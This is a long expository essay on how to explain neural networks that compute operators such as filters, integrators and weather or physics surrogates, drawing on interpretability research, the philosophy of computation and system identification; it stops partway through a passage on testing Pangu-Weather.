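# Explaining neural networks that compute operators rather than concepts

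## What does it mean for a network to compute an operator rather than handle concepts?

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer. The input is a list of numbers, for example the samples of a sound recording or the temperatures on a weather map. Each layer multiplies its incoming list by a table of numbers, the weights, and then passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Apart from a few additive constants, a network with $n$ layers is the formula

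$$y = F_n W_n \cdots F_1 W_1 x$$

in which $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, each $W$ a table of weights and each $F$ a nonlinear function. The numbers that an inner layer produces for a given input are its activations. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts every weight a little to shrink the error. Nobody assigns a job to any particular layer, so what the layers do is something to find out afterwards.

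Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, the researcher takes a network apart and then asks what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for the part that corresponds to it. A concept here is a property of the input that people can name, such as "dog", "written in French" or "about Paris".

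Most interpretability methods were developed on image classifiers and language models, and they usually rely on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with a thousand activations maps each input to a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of increases and decreases across the thousand activations. Under this hypothesis, the further the activations lie along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Single activations are poor candidates for representing concepts because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which works as long as few of them are active at once.

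Several tools follow from this picture. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the activations whether a concept is present. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and tries to name it. Steering tests cause and effect. The researcher adds a direction to the activations, or rescales a feature, and observes how the output changes. A circuit connects features across layers. In a language model, for example, features for "France" and "capital city" might together raise the probability of the word "Paris".

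Even on language models, SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, and the model then predicted only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They also point to a limit in principle, which is that an SAE decomposes activations, the quantities that pass between layers, but doesn't explain how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. This is a serious gap for a network that computes an operator, because that transformation is what we want to explain.

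### Operators, and one small example

An ordinary function takes a number and returns a number. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (Berner, Liu-Schiaffini et al., 2025) defines an operator as something that takes a function and returns another function. For example, the rule that turns the present distribution of heat in a metal plate into the distribution an hour later is an operator. So are a blur, a derivative, and the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of pure oscillations. A computer only holds samples of these functions on a grid, so in practice the input and output are lists of numbers. Neighbouring entries in a list represent neighbouring points in time or space, so their order matters. Swapping two entries in a temperature map would put the heat in the wrong place, whereas an image classifier could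 swap its output slots for "cat" and "car" without losing anything.

The three-point moving average is about the smallest operator worth analysing, and MIT's *Frequency Response of LTI Systems* (2012), a set of lecture notes, works through it. Each output sample is the mean of the current input sample and the two before it:

$$y[n] = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(x[n] + x[n-1] + x[n-2]\right)$$

This operator is linear. If you add two signals and then average, you get the same result as if you average each and then add, and doubling the input doubles the output. The rule $y[n] = x[n] + 3$ is not linear, even though its graph is a straight line, because doubling the input does not double the 3. The average is also time-invariant, meaning that if you delay the input by ten samples, the output is the same but ten samples later. The rule $y[n] = n^3 x[n]$, which MIT's *Models for Physical Communication Channels*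 (2012) gives as a counterexample, is linear but not time-invariant, because the factor $n^3$ changes with time.

An operator with both properties has a very compact description. Feed it an impulse, a single 1 with zeros on either side, and record what comes out. For the moving average this impulse response is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. Any signal is a sum of impulses of various sizes at various times, so by linearity and time invariance the output is a sum of impulse responses with the same sizes and delays. Take the input 3, 6, with zeros elsewhere. The 3 contributes 1, 1, 1; the 6 contributes 2, 2, 2, starting one sample later; the output is 1, 3, 3, 2. This procedure is convolution. In symbols, with $h$ for the impulse response,

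$$y[n] = \sum_m h[m]\, x[n-m]$$

and, as MIT's *LTI Models and Convolution* (2012) shows, $h$ fixes the response to every possible input.

The same information has a second form, which is often easier to read. When the input to a linear, time-invariant operator is a pure oscillation, the output is an oscillation of the same frequency, and only its size and timing can change. The transfer function lists these changes, frequency by frequency. (MIT's notes call it the frequency response.) If $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per sample, so that the oscillation repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ samples, the transfer function of the moving average is

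$$H(\omega) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + e^{-j\omega} + e^{-2j\omega}\right) = e^{-j\omega}\,\frac{1 + 2\cos\omega}{3}$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. The factor $e^{-j\omega}$ is only a delay of one sample, and it disappears if the average runs over the previous, current and next samples instead. What remains is $(1 + 2\cos\omega)/3$. A constant signal passes through whole. An oscillation with a period of twelve samples keeps 91% of its size, one with a period of six keeps 67%, and one with a period of four keeps 33%. At a period of three, $\cos\omega$ is −1/2 and nothing is left. The arithmetic confirms it: in the sequence 5, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, any three consecutive numbers average 3, so the output is flat.

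The most informative fact about this filter is that it deletes any oscillation with a period of three samples. Its three weights are all 1/3, and none of them individually stands for "period three" or anything else. The deletion depends on all three together. Removing a weight changes which oscillations the filter deletes, rather than removing a third of the effect. Without the last weight it deletes oscillations of period two, and without the middle one it deletes those of period four. In both cases a third of the period-three oscillation gets through. Cataloguing the weights one at a time, or removing each in turn to see which was "responsible", would give a misleading account of a system that one line of algebra explains completely.

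Physics has many formulas of the opposite kind. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses the example of Newton's law of gravity, whose one free constant has a plain meaning. It sets the strength of gravity, so increasing it increases every force in proportion.

Some of this vocabulary carries over to neural networks. A convolutional layer applies a set of learned impulse responses. A fully connected layer, in which every input number can affect every output number, need not be time-invariant, so its impulse response can differ with input position. Each column of its weight table is the response to an impulse at one input position. The transfer function of two linear, time-invariant stages in a row is the product of their individual transfer functions. This analysis fails for the nonlinear functions between layers, because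 they violate superposition and can produce frequencies that the input did not contain.

### The networks in question

A denoiser takes a corrupted signal and returns a cleaner one. A typical small denoiser removes background noise from speech. Its input covers 129 frequencies at eight successive moments.

Other networks invert measurements, working backwards from an instrument's reading to whatever caused it. *Deep neural network processing of DEER data* (Worswick, Spencer and colleagues, 2018) presents one called DEERNet. Structural biologists attach two magnetic tags to a protein and record a faint, noisy oscillation whose frequency depends on the distance between the tags. DEERNet turns that recording into a curve of how probable each distance is. The problem is ill-posed because very different curves can fit nearly the same recording, so a solver has to favour some answers over others.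 Worswick and colleagues split the task into denoising, background rejection and interpretation, which are all operations rather than properties of the input.

In fluid simulation, a coarse grid cannot represent eddies smaller than a grid cell, though those eddies still exert drag on the larger flow. A turbulence closure estimates their effect from the part of the flow that the grid does resolve. A surrogate replaces the whole simulation and reproduces its output with less computation.

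Many surrogates are neural operators, networks whose design treats input and output as continuous functions. The same weights therefore work on coarse and fine grids, and the answers differ only by an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator. As Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, explain, each of its layers contains a convolution that the network carries out by multiplying in the frequency domain, and training sets those multipliers directly. In that one part of the network the weights are, in effect, a transfer function. (DEERNet and the speech denoiser are not neural operators in this technical sense, because they accept only one grid. They still map whole signals to whole signals.)

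AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast take the state of the atmosphere and return its state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, is a single model that does something similar for many kinds of physics. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on nineteen scenarios, from acoustics to astrophysics.

### Where concepts may run out

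Chemists were the first to raise the doubt about concepts. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, argued that networks in scientific computing and signal processing perform abstract transformations that "do not reduce to features or concepts". They saw two difficulties. One is that training leaves the activations of an inner layer in no particular order, so a weight table that implements a clean filter can look like noise. The other is that the established tools suit networks that detect or classify objects, "where identifiable concepts exist", and such concepts may not exist in a network that maps one abstract signal space to another.

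The disorder is less of a problem for concept-finding tools than for anyone reading activations one by one, because a probe can still find a direction after the layer is reshuffled. The second difficulty is more serious. A probe might well find every nameable property of a DEERNet input, such as that the recording is noisy, that the tags sit about four nanometres apart, or that the distances fall into two groups. But knowing that some direction tracks the average distance would not explain how the network got a distance out of an oscillation. Amey and colleagues explained this by reading the layers as a filter and a transform. However, their evidence comes from very small networks, 256 units wide and a few layers deep, and a model the size of Walrus could contain a great deal else.

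Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt in *Physics Steering*. People write text using human concepts, so it is unsurprising that a language model learns them. Numerical physics data "lacks an explicit concept structure". A grid of pressures and velocities has no labels, so a model could only learn a concept such as "vortex" indirectly, through the rules that govern the flow. Fear and colleagues conclude that there is less reason in advance to expect human concepts inside such a model, though they went on to find directions in Walrus that add or remove vortices. Vortices, shocks and fronts have names because the equations of motion make them hold together and travel as units, so a network that has to predict the flow could benefit from tracking them, as forecasters do.

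The evidence so far is mixed. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used an SAE on GraphCast and found features for tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, along with others that are locked to the model's grid and often unrelated to the weather. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, applied the same method to Walrus and found features that recur only intermittently and do not match standard physical quantities cleanly. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) also uses SAEs, but aims for features in a flow surrogate that capture continuous dynamics "rather than discrete semantic concepts". *PhysSAE* (2026) reports features that follow shocks and fronts in networks for twelve different equations, but this evidence is only indirect because these are physics-informed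 networks, each of which represents a single solution as a function of position and time, not an operator. Results in biology are also mixed. According to *From Observation to Insight* (2026), protein models have yielded recognisable concepts, while models of single cells have yielded "a more cautionary tale".

"Operator" and "concept" are two ways of describing a computation, and both may apply to the same network. Either description can fail to explain anything. Every network maps lists of numbers to lists of numbers, so calling one an operator explains something only if the operator has a description much shorter than the weights, such as "a filter that deletes period three". A concept may not explain the computation either, because a probe can often find a direction for a property of the input whether or not the network uses that property. For example, GraphCast steps the atmosphere forward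 in time and has a feature for cyclones. That feature may help to explain why the model treats one patch of ocean differently from another, but it does not by itself explain how the model computes the storm's new position further west.

Whether a concept or an operator explains more depends on the case, and this can be tested. Hospitals often smooth daily admissions with a seven-day average, and a statistician will say that this "removes the weekend effect". That conceptual description is true, but the transfer function predicts more, for example that the average also removes any cycle of three and a half days, which has nothing to do with weekends. A speech denoiser, however, might first detect whether anybody is talking and mute the whole signal when nobody is. A transfer function measured while somebody talks will predict its output badly during pauses, so the explanation needs the concept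 "speech present".

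## What would count as explaining such a computation?

Suppose somebody finds a short formula that predicts a speech denoiser's output. The formula identifies the operation, but it may not show how the layers carry it out or why training arrived at this operation instead of another. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued for decades about how much of this an explanation has to include. They face much the same problem with brains as we do with trained networks, since both have many units, connected in no obvious order, that together seem to perform a recognisable mathematical operation.

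### A function and its surroundings

Neuroscientists often explain an ability by naming a mathematical function that the brain computes. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, calls this function-theoretic explanation. It combines a function that mathematicians already understand from other uses, such as addition or a Fourier transform, with a fact about the surroundings that makes computing it useful. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the early visual system smooths the image and measures how brightness changes across it. This helps an animal see only because sharp changes in brightness usually fall at the edges of objects and shadows in its surroundings.

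Egan's most detailed example is the system that holds the eyes still. Our eyes jump from one position to the next, and between jumps people can hold them steady for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. The brain must therefore store the current position. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief pulses that encode eye velocity and produces a lasting signal that encodes eye position. Position is accumulated velocity, so the network integrates:

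$$p(t) = p(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

On sampled signals the rule is $p[n] = p[n-1] + v[n]$, where $v$ is velocity and $p$ is position, so position is a running total of velocity. If the total starts at zero, this is a linear, time-invariant operator like the moving average, but its impulse response is 1, 1, 1 and so on forever. One pulse moves the eye to a new position, and it stays there. The surroundings in this case are mostly the eye itself, which springs back towards the centre unless its muscles keep pulling, so the muscles need a lasting signal.

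Somebody who recognises that a system is an integrator can predict its response to sequences of pulses that nobody has tried, which a record of past inputs and outputs doesn't allow. Egan adds that the function supplies a standard of correctness. When a drunk person's hand overshoots a cup, we can say that the brain miscalculated the distance to the cup, but nothing in a purely physical description of the neurons counts as a miscalculation.

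This standard is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody specified which function it should compute. Suppose a network keeps 99% of its running total at each step, so that $p[n] = 0.99\,p[n-1] + v[n]$. After 69 steps, half of any stored position is gone. We could call this a faulty integrator, or a different operator that works perfectly. The second description predicts the output better, but the first is more informative about what the network is for. Egan accepts that theorists revise the proposed function when behaviour counts against it, but she gives no rule for deciding whether a mismatch is the network's error or the theorist's.

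### Does an explanation have to name the parts?

Philosophers known as the new mechanists think that a function alone explains very little. Egan quotes one of them, David Kaplan, who proposed in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. Kaplan argues that without such a condition, we can't distinguish a model of how something actually happens from a model of how it might happen.

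Egan replies that the eye-position network fails this condition, although scientists understand it rather well. The network has no special input or output units; each unit connects to all the others, and any of them can receive a velocity pulse. According to Egan, only the state of the whole network represents the eye's position, not any single unit or smaller group of units, so the position in the model corresponds to no component. If Kaplan were right, saying that the network integrates velocity would explain nothing, which Egan finds implausible.

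A network of two units is enough to see what is at stake. Let their activations be $a$ and $b$. At each step, both units take the average of the two activations and add whatever pulse they receive:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + u, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + w$$

Suppose both units start at zero and the first receives a pulse of 4. The activations are 4 and 0, then 2 and 2, and they stay there until the second unit receives a pulse of 2. They then become 2 and 4, followed by 3 and 3. The sum $a+b$ is 4 after the first pulse and 6 after the second, and at every step it equals the total input received so far. The network is therefore an integrator, with $a+b$ as its stored total.

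Neither unit stores anything by itself. If we silence the second unit, the first unit's activation halves at every step, leaving less than a thousandth after ten steps. But once the full network has settled, each unit holds exactly half the total, so a probe on either one could recover the position perfectly. Egan's statement that no single unit represents the position is therefore right if representing the position means storing it, but too strong if it only means that the position can be read from the unit.

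The sum $a+b$ is a direction in the activation space rather than a single unit, and we can test whether it plays the role that the explanation gives it. If we raise both activations by 1, the stored total permanently rises by 2. If we raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1, the disturbance is gone at the next step. These predictions concern what happens between the initial and final states, whereas a network realises the function as long as those two states match its inputs and outputs. So Egan seems too quick to argue that, once Kaplan accepts collective quantities of this kind, Kaplan's condition requires only that some hardware realises the function. For trained networks, mechanists can reasonably count a direction as a part if it passes such tests.

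Mechanists also object that a function merely redescribes behaviour, as Kepler's laws describe the orbits of the planets. Egan answers that planets don't compute their orbits. A function-theoretic model explains a system's success at a task as the result of computing the function, and the solar system has no task to succeed at. A trained network does, because its training rewarded a particular performance, so Egan's distinction applies to it too. But that the network succeeds by computing the function is a claim about its interior, which input-output data cannot fully support.

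Egan says that a full explanation needs the algorithm and the hardware, and that evidence about them makes a proposed function more credible. But she claims that the function already explains something before we have this evidence, just as "somebody lit it deliberately" explains a forest fire to people who know nothing about the chemistry of burning wood.

### Does meaning decide which function it is?

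So far we have assumed that a system computes one particular function. In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) argues that functional properties determine which computation a system performs, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify these properties without mentioning meaning. Many philosophers think the computation also depends on what the system's states represent, but Piccinini treats whether a system computes and whether its states represent anything as separate questions. *Does Computation Require Representation* (2015) supports this by observing that almost any standard example of a computing system can be defined without using representation.

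In Piccinini's developed account, a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on certain differences between the inputs. A calculator's circuits, for example, respond to voltage levels but not to colour or temperature. A device made of another material could therefore follow the same rule, and Piccinini calls such a process medium-independent. The account suits neural networks in one respect, because we can write down every multiplication in a network without knowing whether its inputs are temperatures or sounds.

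Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives the best-developed argument on the other side. His example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output that computes two functions at the same time, with the same voltages. It emits a high voltage (7 to 10 volts) if both inputs are high, a low voltage (0 to 3 volts) if both are low, and a medium voltage (4 to 6 volts) otherwise. If we count only high voltages as 1 and the rest as 0, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we count medium voltages as 1 as well, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR.

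The same ambiguity arises in larger machines. Shagrir combines this gate with a similar one to make a device that adds two binary digits under the first way of counting. Under the second way, the device is just two OR gates side by side. When people use it for addition, we classify it with other adding machines and ignore the OR gates. If they used it for something else, we might classify it as a pair of OR gates and ignore the addition. The voltages are the same in both cases, so something else must determine which computation counts. Shagrir concludes that it is, at least in part, what the voltages represent. For example, the gate computes AND if low and medium voltages represent one thing and high voltages another.

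Here, the computation depends only on which voltages share a meaning. If low and medium voltages both change from meaning "green" to meaning "apple", and high voltages change from meaning "red" to meaning "orange", the computation stays the same.

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, two critics whom Shagrir discusses, deny that we need to choose between AND and OR. They think the gate's real computation is its full behaviour with three voltage levels, and that AND and OR are just coarser descriptions of it. Shagrir replies that this would make computational equivalence very fragile. Even if two sensors did the same job by the same logic, we would have to say that they compute different things if one turned out to distinguish an extra voltage level.

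The argument also challenges Egan's view that the mathematical function is a real feature of the system and everyday meaning is only a helpful gloss. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes an OR gate whose inputs come from the left and right sides of an arm's gripping surface. If a high voltage means contact, a high output means contact on at least one side. If a low voltage means contact instead, a low output means contact on both sides, so AND better explains what the arm does. Shagrir says Egan has not yet explained what settles such cases. He acknowledges that other philosophers have answers that appeal to the gate's causal connections or environment rather than to meaning.

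A trained network's numbers don't have to be sorted into 0s and 1s, so we can always take Dewhurst's option and simply state the arithmetic. But a milder form of the ambiguity remains. Suppose a layer averages each input with its two neighbours. If neighbouring inputs are successive moments, this is the filter that deletes oscillations with a period of three samples. If they are neighbouring frequencies in a spectrum, the same averaging multiplies the underlying recording by a curve of the form $(1 + 2\cos\theta)/3$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$ over the length of the recording, so it weakens certain moments instead of certain frequencies. To choose the useful description, we need to know what the inputs stand for. We know this from the training data at the network's input and output, but nobody has specified what the values in the inner layers mean.

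Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, raises a different objection to Piccinini's account. A cylinder lock's purpose is to respond to the heights cut into a key, and the key's colour and temperature make no difference. By Piccinini's definition the lock is a computer, and so is a lawn sprinkler. Requiring that somebody define the rule abstractly in advance, as engineers do for a digital circuit, would exclude these devices, but it would also exclude brains, because nobody defined their rules in advance. Maley instead proposes making representation a requirement for computation again. A differential gear in a car lets the wheels turn at different speeds. The same gear in a mechanical analog computer does arithmetic, because there its rotation represents a number.

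Trained networks fall on both sides of this dilemma. They certainly compute, because programmers define their additions and multiplications in advance. But researchers have to discover which operator those steps together compute, as they would in a brain, because nobody defines it.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends representational content against Egan more directly. For Egan, content can count as part of an explanation only if scientists use it to tell one internal state from another and something other than their convenience determines what it is. Heemskerk's example, meant to meet both conditions, is a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that face cells compute a dot product, in which a cell multiplies each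 of the 50 numbers by a weight of its own and adds the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that, since both kinds compute a dot product, only content distinguishes them.

This is not a very convincing objection to Egan, because dot products with different weights are different functions. Every unit in an ordinary neural network layer computes a dot product before its nonlinear step, and nobody concludes that all the units do the same thing. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights, which depend only on the features of faces the cell responds to. But Egan's account already allows for facts about how internal states vary with things outside the system.

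Heemskerk's second, more useful condition is that the rest of the brain must be able to decode the content, because experimenters can often extract more from a group of cells than later cells can use. Heemskerk grants that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they themselves could decode, and that the brain's use of the same information is still a hypothesis. In a trained network, we can check exactly what the next layer can use. Let $W$ be the next layer's weight matrix and $d$ a direction in the activation space with $Wd = 0$. Moving the activations along $d$ then has no effect on the next layer, however well a probe can read their position along $d$. The difference between the two units of the small integrator is one such direction.

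### The steam engine's governor

The best-known test case for these positions is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed even when its load changes. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

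In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as a model for thinking about the mind. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Watt's device has no such sequence of steps, and van Gelder argued that it has no representations either. Its behaviour follows from an equation for the arm angle $\theta$, measured from the vertical:

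$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \Omega^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the spindle's speed of rotation, $\ell$ the length of the arms, $g$ the strength of gravity and $r$ the friction. When the arms have swung out and settled at a steady angle, the equation reduces to $\cos\theta = g/(\ell\,\Omega^2)$. With arms half a metre long, the angle is 45 degrees at about 50 revolutions per minute and 60 degrees at about 60 revolutions per minute.

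In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel reviews van Gelder's four reasons for denying that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed. First, people who explain the governor never mention representations. Second, correlation between two things doesn't make one a representation of the other. Third, the angle and the speed don't even correlate properly, because the angle lags behind whenever the speed changes. Fourth, the two continually influence each other, a relationship that van Gelder considers too subtle for the idea of representation to capture.

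Bechtel answers that a representation needs a user as well as a correlation, and that the governor's valve linkage is such a user. The valve can't respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. The lag only means that the angle is briefly wrong, and any account of representation has to allow for errors. The mutual influence doesn't rule out representation either, because one thing can stand in for another and also affect it.

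Bechtel is right that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, at least in a modest sense of "represent". If we held the arms at 60 degrees, the angle they reach at 60 revolutions per minute, while the engine turned at 50, the valve would close further, just as it does when the engine really runs at 60. Steering provides the same kind of evidence in a neural network. But the claim covers only part of the governor's behaviour. Below about 42 revolutions per minute the half-metre arms hang straight down whatever the speed, so the angle represents only that the engine is slow. We also can't tell from "the angle represents the speed" whether the engine will settle down after a disturbance or keep surging. That depends on the friction, the lag and the strength of the linkage, and to work it out we need van Gelder's equation together with a similar one for the engine.

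The governor is an awkward case for Piccinini, who classes it as a control system and not a computer. Maley points out that it satisfies Piccinini's own definition of computation, since the mechanism responds only to angles and speeds. The governor is also awkward for Maley, because if computing means processing representations, and Bechtel is right that the angle is a representation, then the governor computes after all.

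### Four tests

Much of this disagreement comes from people wanting different things explained. Some want to know which function a system computes, others how its parts compute it, and others why that function suits the task. For the eye-position network, the function is integrating velocity, the mechanism is feedback between the units that preserves the total, and the reason is that the eye muscles need a lasting signal. None of these answers follows from the others. Many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. For example, a pocket calculator and a brain can both add, but almost certainly by different steps.

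Four tests for an explanation of a trained network follow from this.

1. It reproduces the outputs. We give the network and the explanation the same inputs and measure the difference. The error needs a yardstick, because a trivial rule can do well. Over a few minutes, "nothing changes" is a good weather forecast, so an explanation of a network that takes short time steps has to beat it.
2. It matches the internal parts. The quantities in the explanation correspond to activations, directions or weights, and changing them has the effects that the explanation predicts.
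3. It predicts behaviour to which nobody fitted it. This includes inputs of a new kind, and also failures. A table of stored answers can pass the first test and will fail here.
4. It says why the operation suits the task, by citing facts about the signals, the noise or the physics. We can check this by changing those facts. If a denoiser removes high frequencies because the noise in its training data was a hiss, then a copy trained on a low hum should remove low ones.

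The first and third tests concern which function the network computes, the second how it does so, and the fourth why. All four apply only to descriptions that people can follow. Otherwise, a second network trained to imitate the original might pass the first and third tests without helping us understand the original any better. Egan's requirement that mathematicians already understand the function rules out such a network as an explanation.

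The philosophers would not all accept the whole list. Egan would weaken the second test, because she thinks an explanation doesn't require a match with the parts, although a match is good evidence for an explanation and part of a complete one. Kaplan would make the second test decisive and drop the fourth, because he regards a correct mapping onto the mechanism as sufficient. Piccinini could keep all four, since purpose is part of his account, but he would identify the function without referring to what the signals mean. Shagrir and Maley would object that the first test is incomplete until we know what the outputs represent, because what they represent can determine which outputs count as the same. Heemskerk would make the second test stricter, so that a direction represents a property only if later layers can recover that property. Van Gelder would relax the second test and accept equations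 for the whole system that pass the first and third.

Egan's leniency about the second test makes sense for brains, where researchers often know what function is being computed long before they can trace the cells that compute it, but it is harder to justify for a trained network, where researchers can inspect every weight and activation.

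## What can be learned by feeding a network test signals?

Engineers often have to describe a system they can't take apart, such as an amplifier in a sealed case. In a method called system identification, they feed the system inputs they choose, record the outputs, and fit a mathematical model to the inputs and outputs. The method suits neural networks well because we can feed a network any input we like, and most networks always return the same output for the same input.

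### From test signal to model

Identification has four ingredients, according to Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*: the data, a set of candidate models, a criterion for choosing among them, and a check of the result. Suppose we suspect that a small network's output is a weighted sum of its two previous inputs. With $u$ for the input, the candidates are

$$y[n] = a\,u[n-1] + b\,u[n-2]$$

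and the task is to find $a$ and $b$. If we feed in an impulse, the output is first $a$ and then $b$. A step, which jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, gives $a$ and then $a+b$. A sine sweep is an oscillation whose frequency slowly rises, and it traces the transfer function one frequency after another. Random noise contains every frequency at once. With noise, we look for the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's output and the network's. Finally, we give both of them a fresh signal and compare the results.

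Some inputs cannot determine the weights $a$ and $b$. If $u$ is always 1, the output is always $a+b$, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit exactly as well as 2 and −1. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 reveals only the difference between the weights. The input has to excite every behaviour we want to identify, and a model can fit the data perfectly even when the input fails to do so.

Surrogates can go wrong in the same way, because training one is a kind of system identification, with nature as the system and the historical record as the test signal. ACE2-ERA5, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, takes sea surface temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentration as inputs and reproduces the observed warming over land. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which the sea warms while carbon dioxide rises. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite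 era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) separated the two inputs by fixing carbon dioxide and letting the sea warm as observed. ACE2-ERA5 then lost all its land warming. Physics-based models run with carbon dioxide and other external influences fixed keep about two-thirds of theirs between 1981 and 2014 (0.60 °C instead of 0.90 °C). ACE2-ERA5 had learned to produce land warming from carbon dioxide, while the physics-based models get it mostly from the sea, and the historical record couldn't reveal this difference because both inputs rise together in it.

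### When the network is not linear

A linear, time-invariant operator returns only the frequencies it receives, so a pure oscillation is a good detector of nonlinearity. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, use the example of a device that cubes its input:

$$(2\cos\omega t)^3 = 6\cos\omega t + 2\cos 3\omega t$$

The output contains an oscillation at three times the original frequency. In practice, engineers add up many sines, leave out certain frequencies, and look for output at those frequencies.

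We can still fit a linear model to a nonlinear system. The best linear approximation is the linear system whose output comes closest to the real one in mean squared error, averaged over a chosen family of inputs. Take the rule $y = u + 0.1u^3$, and let $u$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The rule has no memory, so the approximation is a single gain $g$. Minimising the average of $(y - gu)^2$ gives

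$$g = \frac{E[uy]}{E[u^2]} = \frac{s^2 + 0.1\cdot 3s^4}{s^2} = 1 + 0.3s^2$$

where $E$ denotes the average, and the average of $u^4$ for Gaussian noise is $3s^4$. At $s = 1$ the gain is 1.3, and at $s = 2$ it is 2.2. Two careful experimenters could therefore study the same system, make no mistakes, and report different operators. Even the loudness of the input isn't enough to settle the matter. A sine wave with the same variance as the noise at $s=1$ gives a gain of 1.15, because it never reaches the rare large values that noise does.

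The linear approximation also gets worse, missing about 3% of the output's variance at $s=1$ and about 17% at $s=2$. Schoukens and colleagues fitted a linear model to the response of an electronic circuit that imitates a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They used random noise as the input, then tested the model on noise that slowly grew stronger. They found that the model did well until the noise exceeded the level used for the fit, and then failed completely. Measurements of a nonlinear system don't determine its behavior outside the range they cover, so Schoukens and Ljung advise against ever extrapolating a nonlinear model unless physical knowledge supports it.

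One way out is to put the nonlinearity into the model. A Volterra series extends convolution by adding weighted products of past inputs:

$$y[n] = \sum_i h_1[i]\,u[n-i] + \sum_{i,j} h_2[i,j]\,u[n-i]\,u[n-j] + \cdots$$

The first sum is ordinary convolution, the second contains all products of two inputs, the third contains all products of three, and so on. The cubic example needs only two terms, $h_1[0] = 1$ and $h_3[0,0,0] = 0.1$, which describe it correctly at every loudness. *Volterra Kernel Identification using Regularized Orthonormal Basis Functions* (2018) explains that such a series can closely approximate any time-invariant system that responds only to past inputs, if their influence fades over time.

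The difficulty is the number of terms. *Sparse Volterra and Polynomial Regression Models* (2011) gives the count, for $L$ input values and products of up to $P$ of them, as

$$\binom{L+P}{P}$$

With ten input values there are 66 coefficients at second order and 286 at third. The small speech denoiser described earlier has $129 \times 8 = 1032$ input values, so each of its output numbers would need 534,061 coefficients at second order and about 184 million at third. Most applications stop at second order, according to *Coarse-Grained Nonlinear System Identification* (2020). A second-order series would miss the cubic term in our example. Volterra series also can't represent chaotic systems, because the response of a Volterra series to a repeating input always repeats with the same period, so they can't represent a weather model's long forecasts.

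### Testing a weather model against known physics

For a large network, it is more practical to choose a few test signals to which physicists already know the correct response. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) applies this approach to Pangu-Weather, a forecasting network from Huawei whose input and output each contain about 70 million numbers.

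The weather changes even when nobody disturbs it, so they first had to make it stand still. They took the average atmosphere for a season, $\bar{x}$, and computed how much the network $N$ would change it in one step. They then subtracted this drift at every step:

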